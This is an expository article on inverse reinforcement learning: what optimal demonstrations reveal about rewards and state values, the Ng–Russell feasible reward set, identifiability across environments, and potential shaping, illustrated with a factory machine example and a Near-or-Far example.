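# What optimal demonstrations reveal about rewards and state values in inverse reinforcement learning

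## Background: rewards, values and the problem of inferring them from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, from its behaviour. An observer watches the agent's choices and looks for a reward function under which those choices would earn as much reward as possible. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

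The inverse problem arises wherever people have records of decisions but not of what the results were worth to those who made them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots.

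### Markov decision processes

Both directions use the same model of the agent's situation, the Markov decision process (MDP). A simple example is a factory owner whose only machine wears out.

A state describes everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here the machine is either good or worn. An action is something the agent can do in a state. In this example, the owner can run the machine for the day or repair it. The transition model, P(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the machine came to be worn. The reward is the payoff for the day.

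| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | good or worn, probability ½ each | 10 |
| good | repair | good | 0 |
| worn | run | worn | 2 |
| worn | repair | good | 0 |

Finally, the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each day of waiting. With γ = ½, a reward of 10 tomorrow is worth 5 today, and the same reward a day later is worth 2.5. Such a low γ implies a very impatient owner, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The states, actions, transition model and discount factor together form the environment, and adding a reward completes the decision process.

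In the table, the reward depends on both the state and the action, and is usually written r(s,a). Many papers use a reward that depends only on the state, written R(s). In the machine example, this would mean that the owner received 10 on every day that began with a good machine, whatever happened next. An observer can infer more about one form of reward than about the other.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. "Run a good machine, repair a worn one" is a policy. Its state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward:

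V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. The value of a state is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next, so the owner's policy gives two equations in two unknowns:

V(good) = 10 + ½ [ ½ V(good) + ½ V(worn) ]

V(worn) = 0 + ½ V(good)

The solution is V(good) = 16 and V(worn) = 8. With more states, the same calculation takes matrix form. If P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and r_π is the list of rewards the policy earns in each state, then V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*), so every policy has exactly one value function. The formula is linear in the reward, so doubling every reward doubles every value.

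The action value Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a once and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summed over next states s′.

If the owner runs a worn machine for one day and then goes back to the usual rule, the value is 2 + ½ × 8 = 6. Repairing it at once is worth 8, so delaying the repair is a mistake.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The value under an optimal policy, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

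V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ].

The owner's policy passes the test. In the worn state the larger of 6 and 8 is 8, and in the good state the larger of 16 (run) and 8 (repair) is 16, which match the values already computed. Only one function can pass, because putting two different guesses for V* into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Since γ is less than 1, two different functions cannot both come out unchanged.

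Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that an optimal agent typically uses a single action in each state, and that this choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. For example, if the reward for running a worn machine rises from 2 to 3.9, the owner may still repair it every time. At 4, running and repairing are equally good, and just above 4 the owner never repairs it. A large change in the reward can therefore leave the behaviour unchanged, which accounts for almost all of the difficulty of the inverse problem.

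### The inverse problem and its history

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the environment and the behaviour of an expert (the agent whose choices serve as the demonstration) and has to find the reward. An observer of the factory would have the table without its last column. Even if the observer knew three of the four rewards, they could infer from the owner's habit of repairing worn machines only that the missing one is at most 4. If they knew none, they would have a system of linear inequalities in four unknowns.

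Control engineers asked the question first. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) looked for the criterion functions that lead to a given optimal policy under a problem's constraints. They found methods for solving some simple cases. Most histories begin a year later, with Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). Kalman considered a system with linear dynamics and one control variable, along with a controller that responds in fixed proportion to the state, and looked for all the quadratic performance indices that this controller optimises.

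The main theorem there is that a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic loss if and only if its return difference has absolute value at least one at every frequency. To find the return difference, engineers cut the feedback loop at one point, feed in a signal of unit size and subtract the signal that comes back. Some stable controllers fail this test, so they optimise no such loss. Markov decision processes with unrestricted rewards have no counterpart to the test, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal. A suitable reward therefore always exists, and the only difficulty is identifying which one the expert has. According to *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020), later control theorists extended Kalman's results to nonlinear cost structures and to systems with several inputs.

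Economists took up the problem to learn people's utility functions from their choices. Cao and colleagues cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work, in which actions have immediate outcomes, and Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand over time. Rawat and Rust trace another line of work, from McFadden's 1973 models of one-off choices to Rust's own 1987 extension of them to sequences of choices. That work grew into the field of dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves that the field's standard model is mathematically the same as one that machine-learning researchers use for experts who choose partly at random.

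In machine learning, the problem dates from Stuart Russell's conference abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to write down. Russell also saw that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

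### Why the reward and not a copy of the behaviour

An observer who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour can use imitation learning, which is easier. It fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions and does not assume that the expert optimises anything. A good copy of the expert's policy is enough if the environment does not change.

Problems arise when the world changes, which Cao and colleagues explain with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976 against the forecasting models of the time. Those models described how people had behaved under existing government policy. But people choose their behaviour in response to policy, so a new policy changes the patterns that the forecasts rely on. To predict how people will respond, a forecaster needs to know something that the policy doesn't change, such as their preferences.

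The same thing happens in the factory. Suppose that spare parts get worse, and a repair now restores a worn machine only half of the time. The old policy is then worth 15 in the good state and 5 in the worn state. If running a worn machine earns 2, running it for a day before returning to the old policy is worth 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5, which is less than 5, so repairing is still right. If it earns 3, the total is 5.5 and the owner should stop repairing. Both rewards are below 4, so they led to the same behaviour while the parts were good. A copy of the owner's old rule would go on repairing in either case. An observer who inferred a reward would do better than the copy only if that reward was the right one, which is why Cao and colleagues insist that finding a reward that fits the behaviour is not enough to predict what happens in other settings.

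Denmark's car taxes illustrate this argument on a national scale. The country has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence of what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from car ownership and trading under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol makes most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and reduces carbon dioxide emissions. Denmark had not tried this policy, and the accuracy of these predictions depends on how accurately the preferences were inferred.

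Roboticists want to infer the reward for a similar reason. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that even a change in the noise of the transition model can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred a preference function for route planning, with 360 million parameters, from 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A preference for quick, flat or scenic roads can be used to plan any journey, including one between endpoints that no recorded trip connects.

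### What the basic theory assumes

The basic theory assumes finitely many states and actions, so a reward is a finite list of numbers. It also assumes that the observer knows the transition model and the discount factor. A wrong discount factor would distort the inference. If the machine's owner had γ = 0.9 instead of ½, with the other rewards as in the table, repairing a worn machine would be optimal as long as the reward for running it was at most about 6.2. An observer who wrongly assumed ½ would put the limit at 4 and exclude rewards between 4 and about 6.2 that the owner might have.

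The strongest assumption is that the expert is fully optimal, meaning that the expert takes an action with the highest value in every state. Real data contradict this. Rawat and Rust point out that different people in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a model with one best action per state cannot explain. Economists respond by assuming that each person also sees something the observer does not, and machine-learning researchers often add a bonus for randomness to the expert's objective. Full optimality is still the natural starting point, because it isolates what follows from knowing only that each choice was at least as good as the others.

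### Identification and estimation

An observer can fail to find the reward because they have too little data, or because several rewards are compatible with the behaviour however much of it they see. Estimation is the study of what can be learned from finite data, and identification is the study of what could be learned from unlimited data.

Cao and colleagues separate sampling error from failure of identification by splitting the task into two steps. The observer first estimates the policy by counting the share of visits to each state on which the expert took each action. As the number of visits to every state grows, these shares converge to the true probabilities. The second step takes the policy as exactly known and determines which rewards are consistent with it. Sampling error arises only in the first step, so any ambiguity that remains in the second is a failure of identification.

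If an expert is fully optimal and has one best action in each state, the policy is very easy to estimate, because a single visit to a state shows what the expert does there. A few days at the factory are enough to learn the owner's whole rule. A thousand more days would add nothing, and the reward for running a worn machine could still be anything up to 4. But trajectories contain no choices in states the expert never enters. Ng and Russell therefore gave separate algorithms for an observer who knows the entire policy and for the more realistic case of an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories.

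Counting can also recover the transition model, but only for actions that the expert takes. If an owner always repairs worn machines, the observer never sees what happens when a worn machine keeps running. The observer needs this information from another source to compare the two actions, so the basic theory assumes that the transition model is known.

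## The inequalities implied by one optimal policy

The feasible reward set consists of every reward function under which the expert's policy π is optimal in the known environment. Here π picks one action in each state, and the observer knows which action it picks in every state. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, credit the idea to Ng and Russell. For rewards that depend only on the state, a theorem in their *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the set exactly.

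### The Ng–Russell theorem

The proof starts from a test for optimality that uses only the policy's own action values, Q^π(s,a). The policy π is optimal exactly when

Q^π(s,π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s,a) for every state s and every action a.

If some action did better than π's choice in some state, the agent could earn more by taking that action whenever it reached the state, so π would not be optimal. If no action does better in any state, V^π satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V*, so π is optimal.

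It is therefore enough to check single departures from the policy. An environment with ten states and four actions has more than a million policies that pick one action per state, but only 30 single departures from each.

With a state reward, the test reads

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

The agent receives R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels. The factor γ then divides out, and only the expected value of the next state is left on each side. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through this cancellation line by line and collects the results for all states into one matrix inequality:

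P_π V^π ≥ P_a V^π for every action a.

Row s of P_a lists the probability of each next state after action a in state s, so row s of P_a V^π is the expected value of the next state. The inequality has to hold in every row.

The observer cannot see the values any more than the rewards, but the two are linked by V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Substituting this gives the theorem. The policy π is optimal for the reward R if and only if

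(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The observer knows everything in this expression except R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in R. Ng and Russell stated the condition for a policy that takes the same action a₁ in every state, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents it the same way. This version is just as general, because the observer can relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always a₁.

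Each state contributes one inequality for each action the expert did not take, for a total of |S|(|A| − 1). *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists them separately for each state and action. Komanduru and Honorio add in that paper that if every inequality is strict, π is the only optimal policy. If an inequality holds with equality, the expert was indifferent between the action taken and the alternative.

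The entry of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π. The weight on R(s′) in each inequality is therefore how many more discounted visits to s′ the agent can expect if it takes the expert's action now instead of the alternative.

### A worked example: Near or Far

The following environment has four states, and γ = 0.9. From Start, one action leads to Near, where the agent stays forever. The other leads to Detour and then to Far, where the agent also stays forever. Transitions are deterministic, and the two actions have the same effect everywhere except at Start. The expert goes to Near.

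The formula gives 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 inequalities, but three of them are just 0 ≥ 0, because at Near, Detour and Far there is no real choice. The inequality at Start depends on how often the agent visits each state after its first move:

| State | Discounted visits via Near | Discounted visits via Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | −1 |
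| Far | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, and the 9 is the same sum beginning one step later. The expert's choice is optimal exactly when

10 R(Near) ≥ R(Detour) + 9 R(Far).

The observer can conclude nothing more than this inequality. R(Start) does not appear in it because the agent collects that reward once whichever way it goes, so the value of R(Start) does not affect the choice.

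The inequality does not imply that Near has a higher reward than Far. If the reward is 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 1.1 in Far, the left side is 10 and the right side is 9.9. Choosing Near is optimal even though Far gives more reward per step, because the step in Detour gives no reward and delays the rewards that follow. The choice also doesn't limit R(Far) on its own. If the reward in Near is still 1 but the reward in Detour is -90, the reward in Far can be 11 and the right side is 9.

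The discount factor determines how misleading the natural guess can be. For a general γ, the inequality becomes

R(Near) ≥ (1 − γ) R(Detour) + γ R(Far).

If Near's reward is 1 and Detour's is 0, Far's reward can be at most 2 when γ is 0.5, about 1.11 when γ is 0.9, and about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the delay in reaching Far barely reduces its value to the expert, so an observer who knew that Detour's reward was 0 could take the choice of Near as good evidence that Near's reward is about as large as Far's, or larger.

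### The shape of the feasible reward set

A reward on four states is a point in four-dimensional space. Each inequality other than 0 ≥ 0 restricts the reward to one side of a flat boundary through the origin, which is a half-space. The feasible reward set is the intersection of these half-spaces. It is a cone, meaning that adding two feasible rewards or multiplying one by a positive number gives another feasible reward.

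The zero reward is in every such cone, since every coefficient times zero is zero. Every constant reward is also in every such cone, because if each state has reward c, then each state has value c/(1 − γ) and it makes no difference where an action leads. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this algebraically by substituting a constant reward into the left side of the theorem and showing that the result equals γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the result must be zero.

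The weights in the worked example, 10, −1 and −9, add up to zero because the agent makes the same total number of discounted visits on either route. Any extra discounted visits to one state are offset by fewer visits to others.

Seeing the expert choose Near rules out exactly half of the possible reward combinations if the observer initially thought all combinations of rewards between 0 and 1 equally likely. Because the coefficients in the inequality sum to zero, replacing every reward R(s) by 1 − R(s) reverses it, so the combinations form pairs with one member on each side of the boundary.

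The inequalities usually leave many feasible rewards. If the expert's true reward satisfies every inequality strictly, apart from those that reduce to 0 ≥ 0, then any small enough change to its entries gives another reward that satisfies them all. Further observation of the same policy in the same environment cannot distinguish the true reward from these others.

There are exceptions, and the factory from the background section is one. Its owner runs a good machine and repairs a worn one. Suppose an observer insists on explaining this with a reward that depends only on the state of the machine. Running a good machine leaves it good or worn with equal probability, while repairing it keeps it good, so the choice to run implies

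½ V(good) + ½ V(worn) ≥ V(good), or V(worn) ≥ V(good).

Repairing a worn machine makes it good, while running it leaves it worn, so the choice to repair implies V(good) ≥ V(worn). The two values must be equal, which requires a constant state reward, and every policy is optimal under a constant reward. The owner's actual rewards differ between actions in the same state, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent. If an observer finds that only constant rewards are feasible, the class of rewards being considered is probably too narrow.

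Komanduru and Honorio classify inverse problems geometrically. They treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point and find where the origin lies relative to the smallest convex shape containing all the points. If the origin is outside, some reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal. If it is on the boundary, some nonzero reward fits but none makes the policy strictly optimal, as in the factory with state rewards. They also describe a third case, in which the origin is in the interior and no nonzero reward fits. This case cannot occur, because the coefficients of each inequality add up to zero. Every constant reward therefore fits, and all the points lie in one flat slice of the space, so the shape has no interior. The mistake does not affect the paper's main results, which concern only policies that some reward makes strictly optimal.

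### What the observer learns about values

The inequality P_π V ≥ P_a V restricts the state values directly, and for state rewards it is the only restriction on them. To see this, take any list of numbers V that satisfies it and define the reward

R = V − γP_π V.

Under this reward, V is the value function of π, because it equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Since V also satisfies the inequality, π is optimal. Each possible V therefore corresponds to exactly one feasible reward, and the observer can describe the feasible set using either rewards or value functions.

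In the worked example, the restriction is V(Near) ≥ V(Detour). With rewards of 1 at Near, 0 at Detour and 1.1 at Far, V(Near) is 10, V(Detour) is 9.9 and V(Far) is 11. The expert goes to Near even though Far is worth more, because the choice at Start is between Near and Detour. This choice does not restrict V(Far). For example, if V(Near) is 10, V(Far) can be 1,000 when the reward at Detour is −900, which makes V(Detour) 0.

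The discount factor γ does not appear in P_π V ≥ P_a V, so an observer who does not know how patient the expert is can still conclude that Near is worth at least as much as Detour. The observer needs γ only to convert this inequality into a constraint on rewards.

The expert's choices reveal only a partial ordering of state values, without the size of the differences. If the agent had a third action at Start, leading to a state called Side, the observer would learn that Near is worth at least as much as either Detour or Side, but not how Detour and Side compare with each other.

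### Rewards that depend on the action

With a state-action reward r(s,a), today's reward no longer cancels. The test for optimality becomes

r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

The left side is V^π(s). The amount by which it exceeds the right side is the gap of action a, meaning what the agent loses by taking a once and then going back to the policy. Writing P_{s,a}V for the expected value of the next state and rearranging gives

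r(s,a) = V(s) − γP_{s,a}V − gap(s,a),

where every gap is at least zero, and the gap of the expert's own action is exactly zero.

A reward is feasible if and only if it has this form. To prove the "if" direction, we take any V and any gaps that follow the two rules, and define r by the formula. The expert's action then gives r(s,π(s)) + γP_{s,π(s)}V = V(s), so V is the value of the policy. Any other action gives V(s) minus its gap, which is no better, so the policy passes the test and is optimal.

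According to *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023), this description first appeared in the 2021 work on transferable rewards, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended it to problems that end after a fixed number of steps. In these problems, each step has its own value function, the value after the last step is zero, and future values are not discounted.

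For the factory owner, the two inequalities in four unknowns are

r(good, repair) ≤ 0.8 r(good, run) + 0.2 r(worn, repair)

r(worn, run) ≤ 0.4 r(good, run) + 0.6 r(worn, repair).

Substituting the factory's rewards into the right-hand side gives a limit of 8 for repairing a good machine and, as before, 4 for running a worn one. Repairing a good machine has an actual reward of 0, so its gap is 8. Running a worn one has a reward of 2, so its gap is 2. The value-and-gap form recovers these rewards. For running a worn machine, for example, it gives 8 − ½ × 8 − 2 = 2.

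A state-action reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The observer can convert these into |S| state values and |S|(|A| − 1) gaps, which is the same number of unknowns, and back again without loss. The demonstration determines only the sign of each gap. It does not constrain the sizes of the gaps or the state values.

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves a lemma that makes this freedom explicit. For any list of numbers v, the reward

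r(s,a) = v(s) − γP_{s,a}v

makes every action optimal in every state, and the optimal value is v. When the agent takes action a, the expected value of the future, γP_{s,a}v, cancels against the same term in the reward, and the total is always v(s). The lemma also has a converse. If every action is optimal and the optimal value is v, the reward must be this one. Batra uses these rewards for a different purpose, to find out what optimal actions imply about the transition probabilities, but they are the value-and-gap form with every gap set to zero.

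The worked example looks very different under such a reward. Let the values be 5 for Start, 0 for Near, 20 for Detour and 100 for Far. The lemma gives these rewards:

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Near | 5 − 0.9 × 0 = 5 |
| Start | go to Detour | 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13 |
| Near | either | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Detour | either | 20 − 0.9 × 100 = −70 |
| Far | either | 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 |

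An agent that goes to Near earns 5 and then nothing. An agent that goes to Detour earns −13, then −70, then 10 on every later step, for a discounted total of −13 − 63 + 81 = 5. The two routes are equally good, so the expert may go to Near. If the reward for going to Detour is −14 instead, going to Near is better by 1 and the expert must go there, even though the state Near has a value of 0 and Detour has a value of 20.

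With state rewards, the same choice implied that V(Near) is at least V(Detour). This conclusion fails with state-action rewards, because the expert may have avoided Detour only because the action of setting out for it has a low reward. To infer from a choice which next state is more valuable, an observer has to assume that the actions add nothing to the reward, or at least all add the same amount. Changing V while keeping the gaps fixed is called potential shaping.

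The same freedom allows rewards that explain the behaviour only by restating the policy. If every value is zero and every gap is 1, the reward is 0 for whatever the expert does and −1 for anything else. A reward of this form is feasible for every policy in every environment, and it makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. An observer who chose it would be no better off than one who had copied the behaviour.

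So far the expert has taken one action per state. An optimal expert may also choose at random between actions, but only if they are equally good, so each action the expert takes must have a gap of zero. Metelli and colleagues point out that the probabilities don't matter. An expert who goes to Near 99 times in a hundred and to Detour once provides the same information as one who chooses each half the time. With state rewards, either expert would turn the inequality at Start into the equation 10 R(Near) = R(Detour) + 9 R(Far), which excludes far more rewards than always choosing Near does.

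### Working with the whole set

There is another route to the same inequalities, which compares complete policies instead of single departures. Give each pair of a state and an action a weight equal to the discounted share of time that the agent spends on it. The list of these weights is the policy's occupancy measure. In the worked example, the expert spends a share of 0.1 at Start and 0.9 at Near. An agent that took the other route would spend 0.1 at Start, 0.09 at Detour and 0.81 at Far. Multiplying the shares by the rewards and comparing the totals gives

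0.9 R(Near) ≥ 0.09 R(Detour) + 0.81 R(Far),

which is the earlier inequality divided by about 11.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the feasible set this way, as the rewards under which the expert's occupancy measure earns at least as much as every other. Checking this directly would require infinitely many comparisons. They reduce these to a finite list of conditions using linear programming, the standard method for optimizing a linear objective under linear constraints. A reward r is feasible if some list of values v satisfies v(s) − γP_{s,a}v ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action, and the expert's expected total reward equals the expected value of v at the starting state. The inequality makes every gap at least zero, and the equation makes the gap exactly zero for the actions the expert takes in the states it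 reaches. This is again the value-and-gap form, except that the gap need not be zero for the expert's choices in states it never reaches.

Kim and colleagues also require all rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. This rules out the zero reward and fixes the scale, since doubling the rewards would make them sum to 2. It still allows the constant reward, which equals 1/(|S||A|) for every state and action, and they warn that a program that searches for any feasible reward may return it.

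Most methods therefore add a rule for picking one reward from the set, which is practical because the constraints are linear. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes the task as inverse optimisation, where the solution is given and the objective is unknown. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) analysed the set of solutions more broadly, including cases where the observer knows only part of the policy or sees a perturbed version of it, and showed that some nontrivial solutions can be written down directly.

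In a small environment, a finite list of inequalities completely describes the feasible set, even though the set contains infinitely many rewards. A computer can use the list to test any proposed reward or to find the range of any quantity that depends linearly on the rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) objects to treating the feasible set as a goal in itself, because no algorithm can output all of its rewards. Its conclusion that the set is only a theoretical tool seems too harsh for small environments.

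For such a range to be finite, the observer usually needs some limits on the rewards, as Amin and Singh assume when they give each reward a known minimum and maximum. Suppose all the rewards in the worked example lie between 0 and 1. The difference R(Far) − R(Near) is then largest when R(Far) = 1, R(Detour) = 0 and R(Near) = 0.9, the lowest value that still satisfies the inequality. The observer therefore learns, without identifying any of the rewards, that R(Far) can be at most 0.1 higher than R(Near), although it might be as much as 1 lower.

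The objection is stronger in large environments. The list needs an entry for each rejected action in each state, and the observer has to know what the expert would do in every state. *Reward Compatibility* notes that an observer can sample the expert's behaviour at least once in each state when the states are few enough to list in a table, but not when there are too many to visit.

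## Reward functions that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

All the rewards in a feasible set explain the same observed behaviour. Some describe the same preferences in different units, just as a price can be given in dollars or in cents. Others describe different preferences that lead to the same actions in one environment but would lead to different actions elsewhere.

### Behavioural equivalence

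Two rewards are behaviourally equivalent for a class of environments if they have the same optimal policies in every environment of that class. Whether two rewards are equivalent therefore depends on the class. In the Near-or-Far example, suppose one agent has a reward of 1 in Near, 1.1 in Far and 0 elsewhere, while another has a reward of 1 in Near and 0 elsewhere. Going to Near is the only optimal choice at Start for both agents, so the two rewards are equivalent for the class that contains only this environment. If a new road led from Start directly to Far, the first agent would take it and the second would still go to Near.

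Amin and Singh use the widest class, which contains every environment with the same states, whatever its actions, transition model and discount factor. If two rewards are equivalent even for this class, the ambiguity between them is representational, and no experiment can resolve it. If the observed behaviour is optimal under both rewards but some other environment would distinguish them, the ambiguity is experimental.

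Amin and Singh illustrate experimental ambiguity with a grid in which an agent can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, unless a wall blocks it. From every square the agent takes a shortest route to a square called x and stays there. One explanation is that x has a large reward and the other squares have none. Another is that a square called y also has a reward, but a smaller one, so the agent passes through y if a shortest route to x allows it but does not stop there. The agent's policy in this maze is consistent with both. Amin and Singh then move the walls. The agent's behaviour in one new maze shows that y has a reward. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

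These choices also constrain the size of the reward at y. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and no square other than x and y has a reward. If an agent settles at y after 4 steps when it could have reached x in 11, then 0.9⁴ R(y) ≥ 0.9¹¹ R(x), so R(y) is at least about 0.48 times R(x). The original maze gives an upper limit, because there the agent leaves y to go to x. If that walk takes 3 steps, leaving is optimal only if R(y) is at most 0.81 times R(x). The original maze alone would allow R(y) to be zero.

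### What remains ambiguous in every environment

Multiplying a state reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, never changes which policies are optimal. To prove this, let the new reward be αR(s) + c, with α > 0. A policy that used to have the value V^π(s) now has the value

αV^π(s) + c/(1 − γ),

because an extra c at every step is worth c/(1 − γ) in total. This formula is the same for all policies, so their ranking in each state does not change. The proof uses nothing about the transition model and therefore holds in every environment.

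Amin and Singh also construct environments to prove the converse for state rewards. If two rewards are equivalent in every environment, they differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. An observer can therefore convert each non-constant reward to one standard version by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values. For example, the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1).

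The constant has to apply in every state, including any state that represents having finished. An agent that loses 1 per step in a maze and nothing after leaving will leave as quickly as it can. If the observer adds 2 to the reward for each step inside but nothing after leaving, the agent gains 1 per step by staying, so it never leaves.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal. An observer who sees one policy in each environment can therefore never rule it out, however many environments they try, even though it is not equivalent to a reward that makes only some policies optimal.

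Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm can get around this. An indifferent agent, whose reward is constant, may behave exactly like an agent with a definite goal. An algorithm that always recognised the indifferent agent would then wrongly identify the other agent as indifferent too. Amin and Singh therefore require the algorithm to find a reward equivalent to the true one only when the true reward is not constant, and accept any answer when it is.

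### Known rewards reveal the scale

A reward's scale is ambiguous only when there is nothing to compare it with. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who brings the same private reward θ to many tasks. Each task adds a known reward, and the person maximises the sum of the two. In the paper's driving example, courtesy towards pedestrians and other vehicles is part of θ and hard to write down, while a reward for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre is easy to specify.

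Suppose that someone living in town A can stay there or move permanently to town B. Their private reward is 0 per day in B and either 1 or 2 per day in A. They stay in A in both cases, so an observer cannot tell which reward they have. If an employer then adds a known reward of 1.5 per day in B, they move if their reward in A is 1 but stay if it is 2.

Amin and colleagues call two private rewards θ and θ′ equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and with every added reward. They prove that this is true only if θ and θ′ differ by a constant. The main step is to add −θ′ to both rewards. A person with private reward θ′ then has a total reward of zero everywhere, so they are indifferent between all policies. A person with private reward θ has a total of θ − θ′, and unless this is constant, there is an environment where they prefer some policies to others. Amin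 and colleagues remove the remaining constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

With known rewards, we can also rule out a constant private reward. Someone indifferent between the towns would move for any payment, so a person who turns down 1.5 per day cannot be indifferent.

### Potential shaping

A reward that depends on more than the state can change in more ways without affecting behaviour. The most general form considered here is R(s,a,s′), the payoff for taking action a in state s when the next state is s′. The table shows three changes to the factory owner's reward. As before, γ is ½, and running a good machine leaves it good or worn with equal probability.

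| | Original | Potential shaping | Redistribution | New gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: run good machine, stays good | 10 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Reward: run good machine, becomes worn | 10 | −2 | 0 | 10 |
| Reward: repair good machine | 0 | −6 | 0 | 7 |
| Reward: run worn machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | −96 |
| Reward: repair worn machine | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| V*(good) | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| V*(worn) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
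| Gap for repairing a good machine | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Gap for running a worn machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where the potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that this preserves the optimal policy. The word "shaping" comes from the practice of giving a learner extra rewards to guide it during training, which the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace to Skinner's work with animals in 1938. The notes also credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

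Along any path, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). The first step adds −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), and the second, after discounting, adds −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂). Each later step also cancels the last term of the step before it, and the last uncancelled term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. Every policy's value in state s therefore falls by exactly Φ(s). The action values in that state fall by the same amount, so the gaps between them do not change.

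The table uses Φ(good) = 12 and Φ(worn) = 0. Repairing a worn machine gains an extra ½ × 12 − 0 = 6, but the owner loses this gain later. If the machine wears out the next day, for example, the change on that day is 0 − 12 = −12, which is worth −6 on the day of the repair. Shaping therefore leaves the owner's behaviour the same but changes its apparent motive. Under the original reward, the owner earns money from production and repairs the machine to produce more, whereas under the shaped reward, the owner earns most from repairs and runs good machines so that they wear out and can be repaired again. The shaped reward also makes a worn machine worth more than a good one, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which state the owner would rather be in.

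Shaping does not change the gaps, so a near-optimal policy stays equally close to optimal, as *Reward Shaping* notes. Shaping also does not change the behaviour of entropy-regularised experts, who choose partly at random.

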